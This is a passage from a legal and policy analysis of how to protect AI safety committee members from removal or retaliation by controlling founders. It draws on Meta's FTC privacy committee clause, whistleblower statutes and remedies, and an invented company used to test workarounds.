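"Safety decision" should include asking for more tests or information, as OpenAI's committee often does. "In good faith" means that the member was honestly trying to protect safety, so a delay meant to help a rival is not protected. The words "even if it was mistaken" prevent the applicant from arguing that a decision was so wrong that it must have been misconduct.

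Holders of a tenth of the shares, rather than a tenth of the votes, have the right to apply, so that investors with low-vote shares can use it. They could bring a case against a founder's ally who never attends meetings. The founder could also apply, and the court should be able to refuse a second application based on the same facts.

The suspension rule is for emergencies, such as evidence that a member is copying a model's files for a competitor. A prediction that the member will vote for another delay would not qualify, even if the delay would cost the company a lot of money. If the court suspends a member, the substitute votes in that member's place, and the founder has no say in choosing the substitute.

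## The Facebook privacy committee order

The closest American precedent for such a clause is weaker than the model and protects directors who oversee privacy. In 2020 the FTC got Facebook, a Delaware company, to change its charter so that a simple majority of the votes could no longer remove those directors just for doing that job. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled most of the votes.

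### How the FTC got the change

Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 by accepting an FTC order. In July 2019 the government accused it of breaking that order by misleading users about their control over their data and what outside companies could see, and by running an inadequate privacy programme. The two sides had already agreed to settle. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook paid $5 billion without admitting the allegations and consented to a new FTC order. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, and the FTC issued the new order four days later. Two commissioners dissented, including Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal later led the Supreme Court to end removal protection at the FTC.

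Facebook also gave up its right to contest the order, so no court has decided whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that refused them. Such a company could fairly have argued that state law governs shareholders' voting power, as the SEC's opponents did in 1990.

### What the order required

Part X of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) gave Facebook 120 days to set up a privacy committee of independent directors who could understand compliance programmes and privacy policies. At least four times a year, managers brief the committee on privacy risks, and then an outside assessor, who reports on the privacy programme every two years, meets the members without management present. Facebook cannot remove the assessor or the employees in charge of the privacy programme unless a majority of the committee agrees. This gives the members a source of information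 that managers do not fully control, and critics say OpenAI's committee lacks one.

However, the committee cannot stop a product. Facebook's *Charter of the Privacy Committee of the Board of Directors* (2020) left management responsible for privacy except where the order, the charter or the law specifically required the committee's approval.

The order also required an independent nominating committee. The board needs the nominating committee's favourable recommendation to appoint a director, nominate a candidate, or add or remove a member of the privacy committee. This limits Zuckerberg's power as chairman of the board, but not as a shareholder.

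To restrain the shareholder, the FTC required Facebook to amend its charter within 180 days, using wording attached to the order as Exhibit 1. Facebook was committing to a change that only its shareholders could approve. The order extended the deadline if anyone sued to block the amendment, as long as Facebook fought the case in good faith.

Zuckerberg took eight weeks to approve the amendment. On 22 June 2020 four entities linked to him, including a family trust and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, signed a written consent approving it. The shareholder notice in Facebook's SEC information statement, reposted on a blog as Whadyaknow's *I own a couple of non-voting shares in facebook* (2020), put their holding that day at about 53.1% of the votes. Nearly all of those votes came from 363.6 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The ordinary Class A shares, which the blog's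 title calls non-voting, carry one vote each. The amendment limited the power to remove these directors. Before it, Zuckerberg could have removed them quickly by the same kind of written consent.

Facebook may not alter the clause while the order lasts. The order binds the company, not Zuckerberg as a shareholder, but that is enough to protect the clause because a Delaware charter amendment needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders.

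### What the removal clause forbids

The clause is in Article VI, section 4(c), of the charter that the company filed when it became Meta in October 2021, attached to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021). (The body of the FTC's order calls it section 4(b), apparently by mistake.) It has two rules:

- Shareholders cannot remove a member of the privacy committee from the board "solely for reasons related to actions taken in good faith" in that role, unless holders of at least two-thirds of the voting power agree.
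- They need the same two-thirds if they remove the member for some other reason "with the intent to circumvent" the first rule.

This is a mild form of prohibited-reason protection, because shareholders can lawfully remove a member for the prohibited reason if the vote is large enough. A simple majority can still remove a member for any other honest reason.

The paragraph just above it allows removal only for cause, so a reader could easily confuse the two. The for-cause paragraph takes effect only once the Class B shares hold less than half of the votes and the board becomes classified. It has no effect yet, because the Class B shares present at the May 2026 annual meeting carried about 61% of all Meta's votes. The charter's ban on written consents starts at the same point. Meta's directors will therefore get these stronger protections only after the Class B holders lose their majority,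 when the directors will need them least.

The two-thirds vote is also a shareholder vote. The board can separately remove a member from the committee by an ordinary majority, once the nominating committee recommends it. The two-thirds clause is in a section on directors' terms and removal, so it probably doesn't protect the committee seat itself.

### How many votes two-thirds takes

A controlling shareholder with a share *h* of the votes needs (2/3 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*) of the other shareholders' votes to remove a member for a forbidden reason. A shareholder with 53.1% needs another 13.6 percentage points from the 46.9% that others hold, or about 29% of their votes.

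| Controller's share of all votes | Further votes needed, in percentage points | As a share of everyone else's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15.7 | 32% |
| 53.1% (Zuckerberg's entities, June 2020) | 13.6 | 29% |
| 59% | 7.7 | 19% |
| 63% | 3.7 | 10% |
| Two-thirds or more | None | None |

The clause counts all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the member. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the votes were represented at its annual meeting that May. At that turnout, a holder of 53.1% of the votes would need about 35% of the other votes present to remove a member. If the clause counted only votes cast, as the German and Indian rules do, the holder would need about 21%.

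Whether a third of outside investors would protect a committee member from removal depends on what the member has done. Few would want to be seen dismissing a director for protecting users' privacy, particularly after a $5 billion penalty. But they might support removing a safety committee member who delays a profitable model, because they may lose more from the delay than the founder does. A voting threshold that works for privacy could therefore fail for AI safety, even with the same shareholders.

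The controller's percentage of the vote can also rise without the controller buying shares, when other Class B holders sell and their shares lose the extra votes, or when the company buys back Class A shares.

### Where the protection fails

Suppose Zuckerberg wants to remove a committee member who has pressed the assessor's complaints hard and has also missed two board meetings. If the missed meetings are an excuse, the second rule applies. If both reasons are real, the first rule doesn't apply, because the privacy work is not the only reason. The second doesn't clearly apply either, so a simple majority may be enough to remove the member. Replacing "solely" with "in any part" could close this gap, but it would also protect a poor director who had annoyed the founder.

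The clause doesn't specify who must prove the reason for a removal, so that burden would normally fall on the member. It also doesn't name anyone to decide, on the day of the vote, whether the threshold is one-half or two-thirds, so the company would have to treat the removal as valid or invalid before a judge had reviewed it. A better clause would presume a forbidden reason if the removal came within, say, a year of a disputed decision, and require the shareholder to prove otherwise.

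The clause also covers only removal, so the nominating committee can still drop a member when the one-year term ends. In 2026 two of the three directors who then did the committee's work, Hock Tan and Tracey Travis, left when their terms ended. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes them as retiring, and nothing in it suggests a dispute, but the clause would not have protected them if there had been one.

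The directors on the nominating committee are not themselves protected from removal. If they refused to recommend removing a privacy committee member, a majority shareholder could replace them for refusing, and the new nominating committee could make the recommendation. The order requires nominating committee members to be independent, but it lets that committee judge whether a director's relationships interfere with independence.

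The clause expires with the order, in April 2040 or 20 years after the government's most recent court complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. It could end sooner, because the FTC can reopen its orders, as it did in 2020 with the 2012 order. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss commissioners at will, so a President on good terms with Meta could install a commission willing to cancel the order, which would end the members' protection without a shareholder vote.

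### Which committee does the work now

The first privacy committee, which started in May 2020, had no AI duties. In May 2024 Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave the renamed committee a wider remit that included "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation." In June 2025 the board disbanded that committee and the audit committee, and gave most of their work to a new audit and privacy committee, which now carries out the FTC's order. The 2024 charter was still on Meta's website in 2026.

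Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee of the Board of Directors* (2025) lists generative AI under product compliance, alongside cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. The committee's three directors also oversee the outside auditor, financial statements, tax policy, transactions with insiders and whistleblower complaints. The new committee met five times in the second half of 2025. A safety committee whose members also had to oversee the quarterly accounts would struggle to review a frontier model properly.

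The 2025 charter slightly weakened the members' position. It dropped a sentence saying that they served until their board terms ended, though the board still needs the nominating committee's recommendation to remove them. It also added that the full board, which Zuckerberg chairs, may take over anything the committee does unless the charter reserves it to the committee alone. The charter still allows only the committee to remove the assessor and the privacy programme's managers, as the order requires. It does not reserve oversight of AI to the committee, so the board could take that over without removing any members.

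The removal clause does not cover the committee's wider remit either. It protects good-faith work on a member's duties "as set forth in the Order," all of which concern privacy. It would probably protect a member who objected to a chatbot because it collected children's data, but probably not one who objected because it helped people break into computer systems, although Meta's own charter assigns that issue to the committee. A safety law should protect members for all of the committee's work, including work the company adds later.

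According to Meta's *Leadership and Governance* page, Nancy Killefer chairs the privacy committee, and the other members are Peggy Alford and John Arnold. Alford also chairs the nominating committee, which would receive any proposal to remove one of the three, and this might make a removal harder to arrange. Meta counts Alford as independent under the FTC's order, but she was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Zuckerberg family's philanthropic organisation, until 2019, and a strict independence rule might have kept her off both committees.

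### The FTC's accusations in 2023

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the 2020 order, alleging that Meta had not fully complied with it and had misled parents about Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. The changes would stop Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* explains that Meta could argue against the changes before the FTC decided. Meta called the move a political stunt and went to court to block it.

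The accusations are weak evidence about the committee. In its proposed order, the FTC treated the Messenger Kids statements as violations of the 2012 order, which means they were made before the committee existed. Failures in the privacy programme after 2020 would be stronger evidence against the committee if the FTC proved them, because overseeing that programme was the committee's main job. Even then, the members might have missed the problems, warned managers who ignored them, or kept quiet because they wanted another term. Only the last would count against the removal clause, and the minutes that might show which happened are not public.

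The proposal to make new products wait for the assessor is more useful to a drafter. It would have let someone outside the company, whom shareholders cannot vote out, delay a release. A state could impose a similar condition on the release of AI models. In April 2026 Meta still described the committee's duties by reference to the FTC's order.

There is no publicly known attempt to remove a member over privacy work. The clause may have discouraged one, but Zuckerberg also had little reason to try. The committee could not block a product, and its members' terms lasted only a year. As chief executive, Zuckerberg also has to certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies in all material respects, which is easier with a functioning committee. If a safety committee stopped a major release, a controlling shareholder would have far more reason to try to remove its members despite the same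 clause.

The order shows that a controlling shareholder will accept a limit on removal in a Delaware charter when the alternative is a long fight with the government. The limit doesn't seem to have hurt the company, whose revenue rose 22% in 2025 to about $201 billion. But its growth is weak evidence against the claim that protected directors make a company unmanageable, since these directors could not delay anything.

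Shareholders have since found another weakness, Zuckerberg's authority to decide whether a director's outside business created a conflict of interest. Under a law that allowed removal for conflicts of interest, a founder with that authority could have helped to create the grounds for removing a member. Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) sets out the proposed settlement of a Delaware lawsuit, which would end this authority. The lead independent director would normally decide instead, with the nominating committee settling disagreements. The settlement would also send a board committee quarterly summaries of whistleblowers' privacy complaints, including reports of breaches of the FTC's order.

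## Remedies for members who are removed or punished

If shareholders removed a member of Meta's privacy committee for doing the job, the member could ask a Delaware court to declare the vote invalid, but the clause provides no compensation for the member and no fine for the company. Anti-retaliation laws, which forbid punishing people for protected acts such as reporting a danger, provide stronger remedies. But legislators wrote most of these laws for employees, and the most independent members of a safety committee are usually outside directors or experts.

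### How a retaliation claim works

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud. The leading case on it, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), involved an employee whose job was rather like a committee member's. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's customers, and regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and gave his own views. Two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business. Murray told his supervisor, who warned him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him, despite a strong recent review. UBS fired him, and a jury found in his favour.

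A claim requires that the person did something the law protects. Murray qualified because he had reported what he believed was an illegal attempt to skew his research. A committee member who delays a model because it might help people break into computer systems would usually not qualify unless the company had misled investors about the danger.

The nuclear industry's whistleblower law is a better model for safety work. The *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, as published by OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting an alleged breach of the nuclear safety statutes, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about one. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act* adds that a report is protected even if made in the ordinary course of the employee's duties. Safety committee members need that rule because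 finding problems is their job.

The nuclear law depends on detailed safety rules that can be breached, and AI has few such rules. An AI statute would therefore have to list the protected acts, including voting to delay a release, requesting more tests and talking to a regulator.

The employee must also have suffered an adverse action. Section 806 covers dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and other discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment." This wording does not clearly cover other ways of punishing a committee member, such as cutting off access to test results or leaving the member off the list of nominees, so a drafter should list those too.

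An employee must also show that the protected act was a contributing factor in the decision, but doesn't have to prove "retaliatory intent," meaning something like hostility. The appeals court in Murray's case had ordered a new trial because the jury was not told that he had to prove such intent, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The contributing-factor test is much easier to meet than the test in Meta's charter, which restricts removals made "solely" for privacy work.

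The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Under the Court's test, it must show that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if that person had not engaged in the protected activity. In the invented example, the founder replaced three members over the March release but said it was to add commercial experience. The founder would have to prove that three people with the same careers who had approved the release would also have lost their seats, which is hard to do if the founder was content with those careers a year earlier.

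UBS objected that employers would be liable for innocent decisions. The Court answered that the same-action defence protects such employers, and that Congress had designed the test to favour employees.

The defence matters most when the employer cites misconduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the Murray test, this timing might be enough to require the company to prove its explanation. But she would first need a law that protected her objection, and section 806 probably would not.

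### Whether the laws cover directors and outside experts

An employee who sits on a safety committee has a reasonable chance of being covered by some whistleblower law. A director or outside expert usually does not, because the statutes protect an "employee" and courts enforce that limit.

The closest case involved an advisory board. Proskauer's *Texas District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Employer-Employee Relationship* describes an insurance agent who alleged violations at American National Insurance and sued on behalf of its shareholders. He claimed that the company retaliated by removing him from its advisory board, cancelling contracts with his business and announcing the end of an office lease. He argued that section 806 protected him as a contractor and an advisory director. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed the claim. It treated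 him as a contractor and held that serving on the advisory board did not make him an employee, because he had shown no duties beyond serving on the board. An outside expert on an AI company's safety panel would be in much the same position.

The nuclear law has the same limit. Lydia Demski alleged that a power company had ended her firm's contracts because she raised safety concerns about the Donald C. Cook nuclear plant in Michigan. The Labor Department's review board dismissed her claim because she was the president and sole shareholder of two corporations. In 2005 a federal appeals court agreed that she was not the power company's employee, so neither body had to decide whether her warnings were right.

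In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to the employees of a public company's contractors. That would help someone who works for an outside testing firm, but it does not make an independent expert an employee. The line between independent experts and employees is also unclear. Morgan Lewis' *DOL Administrative Review Board Fails to Clarify Test* (2020) reports that the Labor Department's review board had applied two different tests to contractors under several environmental laws without deciding which was correct.

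Section 806 also covers only certain employers. The U.S. Department of Labor's digest of rulings, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, describes a case in which the court refused to treat companies that were not publicly traded as covered merely because they had acted for public companies. OpenAI's staff would therefore have little use for section 806 until the company listed its shares. Section 806 does not list directors among the people an employee can sue, as a federal court in New York held in a case described in Proskauer's *SDNY Directors Not Liable for Whistleblower Claims Under SOX*. It does not list shareholders either. A founder who is also an officer could be sued, but would probably argue that signing a shareholder consent was not the act of an officer.

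These definitions decide many cases. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under section 806, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee," which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Staff on a safety committee fit that description well, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, directors and contractors do not. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to the bill before it passed.

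SB 53 protects covered employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A staff member who tells the chief executive that a model meets that threshold is protected. The act does not protect decisions, so a staff member who votes for ninety more days of testing because the results are unclear may not be protected, although that situation is more common.

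The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Chuck Grassley and five colleagues of both parties. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The protections were still pending in August.

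A paid outside director could argue that the bill covers directors. Its definition of who is covered "includes" employees and contractors, which leaves room for others, and it defines an employer as anyone who pays a person for work. The company would reply that a director is neither an employee nor a contractor. Even if the director won, the founder who signed the removal might not count as an employer, because the company pays the director's fees. Unpaid experts could not make this argument. A member who sits on a separate nonprofit's committee, as at OpenAI, may be paid by the nonprofit rather than the company, in which case the company might not count as their employer.

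Other proposals also focus on employees. The draft Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but its three-year limit on state AI laws might suspend some of California's. Utah's *AI Transparency Act*, a 2026 bill, would combine published safety plans with whistleblower protections.

The definition is not difficult to fix. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), which the U.S. Senate passed in May, amends a law on defence contractors by replacing "an employee" with "a protected individual." An AI law could use the same phrase and define it as anyone who serves on a safety committee or works for one, whether or not the company pays them. The law should also forbid retaliation by "any person," so that it covers a founder acting as a shareholder.

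### What each remedy is worth

If a committee member earns $300,000 a year and the founder removes them with 18 months left in their term, they lose $450,000 in pay. Section 806 would give an employee that amount with interest, though a court might subtract what the employee earned in a replacement job. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubles back pay for people who report securities violations, which would bring the award to $900,000. But since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, the Act has protected only people who report to the SEC, so a member who simply voted for a delay would get nothing under it. Grassley's bill would also double back pay.

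In the earlier example, a ninety-day delay costs $1 billion in profit, or about $11 million a day, so the founder can recover the $900,000 with less than two hours of sales. If all three committee members were paid double, the founder could recover the total in less than six hours. Gitau and colleagues make a similar comparison with real figures, noting that a $600,000 award is not a meaningful cost to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

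Back pay may also leave out much of what staff lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as lost pay. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, though the company backed down after press coverage. A law that covers employees on the committee should expressly include lost equity in the compensation.

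Civil penalties, which go to the government, can be larger because they need not match the member's loss, but at the moment they are smaller. LawAI puts California's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 for each violation, against a cap of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $200 million, a fifth of the profit from the early release. The founder would also expect to pay less than that on average, because the company might win the case.

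A legislature is unlikely to approve a payment large enough to reliably outweigh the gain from an unlawful removal. It is better to eliminate the gain, either by giving the removal no legal effect or by barring new releases until someone lawfully fills the seat. The table compares the options in the invented case.

| Remedy | Where it exists or who proposes it | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
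| Back pay | Section 806 and the nuclear law | $450,000, or about an hour of the profit from early release |
| Double back pay | Dodd-Frank and Grassley's bill | $900,000, or about two hours |
| Fixed fine | California, up to $10,000 | Little more than a minute |
| Fine of 1% of revenue | Gitau and colleagues | $200 million, or 18 days, if revenue is $20 billion |
| Reinstatement | Section 806, the nuclear law, Dodd-Frank and Grassley's bill | The member returns, but perhaps after the release |
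| Removal has no effect | The model clause for a safety committee | The member keeps the vote if the company obeys |
| No release until the seat is lawfully filled | A possible condition in a new law | The founder cannot profit from the removal |

The last two remedies work best together. If the law voids the removal but does not bar the release, a founder could treat the replacements as the real committee, sell the model and argue about it in court later. The law should also invalidate any approval by wrongly appointed members. A court could then order the company to switch off a model it runs on its own computers. But it could not recall a model whose files anyone can download, so the bar has to apply before the release.

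The nuclear law is a useful precedent because it separates the safety question from the employment dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not put off dealing with a substantial safety hazard because a whistleblower's complaint is pending, and a finding that there was no retaliation does not count as evidence that the plant is safe. Similarly, a committee's delay should stay in force whether or not the member who voted for it wins the claim.

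Penalties can also apply before anyone loses a seat. An SEC rule prohibits imposing agreements that discourage people from talking to the agency, even if nobody is silenced. Sayidali and colleagues report that one company paid $18 million under this rule. An AI law could prohibit similar agreements with committee members, who may need to talk to a regulator after they leave.

### How long a case takes

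The nuclear law requires the Labor Secretary to investigate a complaint within thirty days of receiving it and to issue an order within ninety. Even if the department met that deadline, its order would arrive as a ninety-day delay ended. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal to the review board. An employee who has no final decision after a year can start again in federal court. Grassley's bill would shorten that wait to 180 days.

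Real cases can take much longer. Demski's complaint has a 2001 case number, and the Administrative Review Board issued its *Final Order of Dismissal* in April 2004. Her appeal lasted until 2005, so she waited about four years to learn that the law did not cover her. UBS fired Murray in 2012. In February 2025, a year after he won in the Supreme Court, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of another error in the jury instructions. Cases that reach the higher courts are slower than most, but even an ordinary two-year case would outlast the 18 months left in the hypothetical member's term, and the member would have no seat to return to.

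An interim order while the case continues therefore helps a committee member more than a large award at the end. The nuclear law requires a preliminary order after a hearing and a recommended decision in the employee's favour. That order can include reinstatement and back pay, but not damages. An order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. Gitau and colleagues criticise Grassley's bill for not providing for interim injunctions. But the bill borrows its procedure from an airline safety law that allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement early in a case, though courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce such orders.

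SB 53 has the best wording on interim relief. Under the text on FindLaw, a court must grant appropriate interim relief if it has reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. The law's other remedies are less clear. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for omitting compensatory and punitive damages, while LawAI expects that an employee who sues could recover damages. A law for safety committees could copy the interim relief rule and extend it to directors and outside experts.

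### Whether a court would make shareholders keep a director

Judges are often reluctant to force people to work together, so in employment cases they sometimes award future pay instead of reinstatement when the two sides have become too hostile. Shareholders would also argue that a board depends on trust, and that a court should not impose a director whom the holders of most of the votes oppose.

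The argument that hostility makes reinstatement unworkable is weaker for a safety committee than for an ordinary job. A reinstated engineer has to take daily instructions from the manager who fired them, but a committee member does not work for the founder, and the committee exists partly because the two will sometimes disagree. Refusing reinstatement because of hostility would also let a founder get around the law by being hostile enough. Delaware's Court of Chancery already decides who holds a disputed board seat, and a reinstatement order would last only until the member's term ended.

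If the statute offers only "appropriate relief," a judge might well award money instead of reinstating the member. The fired inspectors general, for example, were refused reinstatement. A statute that makes the removal ineffective would make the judge's decision easier, because the court would declare that the member never left and would not have to restore a broken relationship. The statute should also treat the loss of a committee seat as irreparable harm and provide that appointing a successor does not prevent the member's return.

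A court order reinstating a member cannot make the founder cooperate. The company might hold the real discussions elsewhere or send the member test results the night before a vote. The court would also need to order access to documents and staff, and fine the company for each day it disobeyed. The remaining committee members and the state attorney general should also be able to apply for the order, since a removed member may not want to spend two years in court against a former employer.

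### Complaints from members who are failing

Companies can reasonably object that strong remedies would attract bad claims. A member who has missed half of the committee's meetings could hear that the company is preparing to act against them and email the attorney general about the danger of the next model. Any dismissal would then look like retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would add a rule, based on a California law, that presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the protected act. With that rule, the email would protect the member even more.

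A release bar creates a bigger temptation to use a weak case to get a settlement. If every day without a release costs the company $11 million, a member with a poor case could demand a very large sum to drop it. The law can prevent this by lifting the bar as soon as the original member, or a substitute whom the founder did not choose, is in the seat. The company could then get a decision on its model while the dispute continued, so the member could not use the delay to demand a settlement.

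The law could withhold the 90-day presumption if the company gave the member written notice of a specific failing before the protected act. The absent member's email would then come too late to create a presumption, though the member could still try to prove retaliation without it. The company's attendance records would probably satisfy the same-action defence. A company might respond by sending every member a critical letter in their first month, so the notice should count only if it describes particular facts that the company can prove.

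Existing laws contain other limits worth copying. The nuclear law does not protect an employee who deliberately causes a safety violation without the employer's direction. Under SB 53, an interim order does not stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. Both laws also screen out weak claims. The nuclear law requires initial evidence linking the employee's protected conduct to the punishment, and SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. A member who wrote to the attorney general without test results to support the warning would struggle to meet SB 53's standard.

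These limits could also cause some honest members to lose retaliation claims, because safety reviewers often suspect a danger before they can point to evidence. For-cause protection serves these members better because the company bears the burden of proof. With that protection in place, retaliation claims are needed mainly for punishments short of removal, such as cuts in pay or access, and for the committee's staff.

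## Ways around the protection, tested on one company

A founder who cannot remove a safety committee's members can still try to change what the committee does, what it learns or which company it belongs to. This section tests each attempt on Larkfield, an invented Delaware corporation whose founder holds 58% of the votes. Three of its nine directors form the safety committee, and the other six owe their seats to the founder. It is March, and the committee has just delayed a new model by ninety days. The annual meeting is in June.

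### How soon the founder controls the committee

Under today's default rules, the founder can replace the committee and have the new members lift the delay in one day. The founder signs a consent that removes the three members from the board and elects three replacements. The board must then put the replacements on the committee, and it can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing. The replacements can sign that agreement in advance, because the Delaware Code lets people who are not yet directors do so, to take effect once they join the board. If one of the other six directors refuses to sign, the founder can remove that director too.

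Suppose a statute forbids removing committee members early without cause but changes nothing else. Larkfield's directors serve staggered three-year terms, one committee member's term ends each year, and the founder controls the nominations. The founder replaces one member in June and another the following June, gaining a majority fifteen months after the delay. The wait would have been about twelve months if the committee had acted just before an annual meeting, and about twenty-four if it had acted just after one. In each case the ninety-day delay takes full effect, but the founder gains control of decisions on later models.

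The statute itself has to require that the three members' terms end in different years. When a company first staggers its directors' terms, Delaware law allows the board to decide which sitting directors go into which group. Without that requirement, Larkfield's board could put all three members in the group whose terms end first, and the founder could replace the whole committee in June.

Longer terms give limited protection. Under the model clause, seats come up two, three and four years after the law starts, and each comes up again every four years. A founder who chose the successors would wait one to three years for a majority, depending on when the dispute began.

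Independent appointment makes a much bigger difference. If a fuller statute adopts the model clause and has an outside trust choose every member and substitute, the founder cannot gain control by replacing members, however long the founder waits. The founder may try to control the trust instead, so the trustees need similar protection and should not depend on the company for their pay. Somebody still has to choose the first trustees, and a statute cannot guarantee a good choice.

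| Law | When the founder can have a majority by replacing members | The ninety-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Today's default | The same day | The new committee lifts it |
| Ban on early removal, staggered three-year terms, founder controls nominations | The second annual meeting, 12 to 24 months later | Runs its course |
| Ban on early removal, staggered four-year terms, founder chooses successors | One to three years later | Runs its course |
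| Fuller statute with independent appointments | Never | Runs its course |

These dates assume that the founder does nothing except replace members. If the statute only bans early removal, the founder has quicker options.

### Changing the committee instead of its members

The board creates its committees and can dissolve them, so the six friendly directors could disband this one in April. Its members would remain directors, with three votes out of nine. It would look better if the board enlarged the committee instead. It could add four of the six friendly directors, say that it wanted more expertise, and win every committee decision by four votes to three.

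Some methods are harder to spot. After the June meeting, the founder has one friendly member on the committee. The board can cut the committee's quorum to a third of its members, or one person, so that member could meet while the other two were away and approve a release alone. The board can also name alternates to sit in for absent or disqualified members. The founder and the friendly directors also have the votes to amend the charter, which could give the friendly member three votes and the others one each. Any of these could give the founder a decision in June instead of fifteen months after the delay.

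A statute can close all of these routes with one clause. It would give the committee three members with one vote each and a quorum of two, allow only the statutory substitutes to stand in, and void any company act that changed these rules. A fixed committee of three might not keep up with a company that releases a model every month, so the trust should be able to add members at the committee's request.

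The founder could also keep the committee's members in place and narrow what they review. Larkfield might call the delayed model an update to an older one and declare that updates need no review. Companies argue about which models need review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

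To close this route, the law should define the releases it covers by the model's abilities and the computing power used to train it. The committee should decide doubtful cases, subject to appeal to a court. It will probably interpret its authority broadly, which may delay minor updates. A deadline of, say, five working days for deciding whether a release needs review would keep these delays short.

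### Cutting off money, staff and information

Delaware boards set directors' pay, so Larkfield's board could cut the three members' fees to zero in April. It could also move the committee's testers to product work and refuse to pay outside evaluators. Such changes are hard to challenge because companies reorganise for many reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company dissolved two teams working on long-term AI risks and let their members look for other jobs there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Campbell found nothing suitable and left.

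The law could set members' fees for the whole term at appointment and reserve a share of the company's development spending for the committee. Half a percent of a $5 billion budget would be $25 million, enough for about 45 engineers at the median Anthropic pay of $557,000. In a quiet year some of that money would go to waste. The law would also need to stop managers from reassigning existing staff without the committee's consent.

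A board's access to information is much harder to guarantee. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the nonprofit's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She also said the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe Altman, The Mendocino Voice reports. Helen Toner, another former director, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a journalist's book, describes a more serious case, in which Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman denies trying to deceive the board and has expressed regret for "the misunderstandings," according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial,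 Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

A statute could require a named executive to certify before each release that the committee has seen every relevant test result, and void any approval if the executive knowingly withheld one. The penalty should fall on the executive, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Executives might respond by sending the committee more documents than it can read, and wider access to test results raises the risk of leaks. Even a good rule would only partly close this route, since members cannot ask for a test they have never heard of.

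### Moving the model or the company

Larkfield could set up a subsidiary with two directors and no safety committee, transfer the model to it and release the model from there. To stop this, the law should cover every company under the same control, and if a model is transferred during a delay, the delay should bind the recipient too. The rule needs an exception for cloud companies that only store the model, because broad wording would cover them as well.

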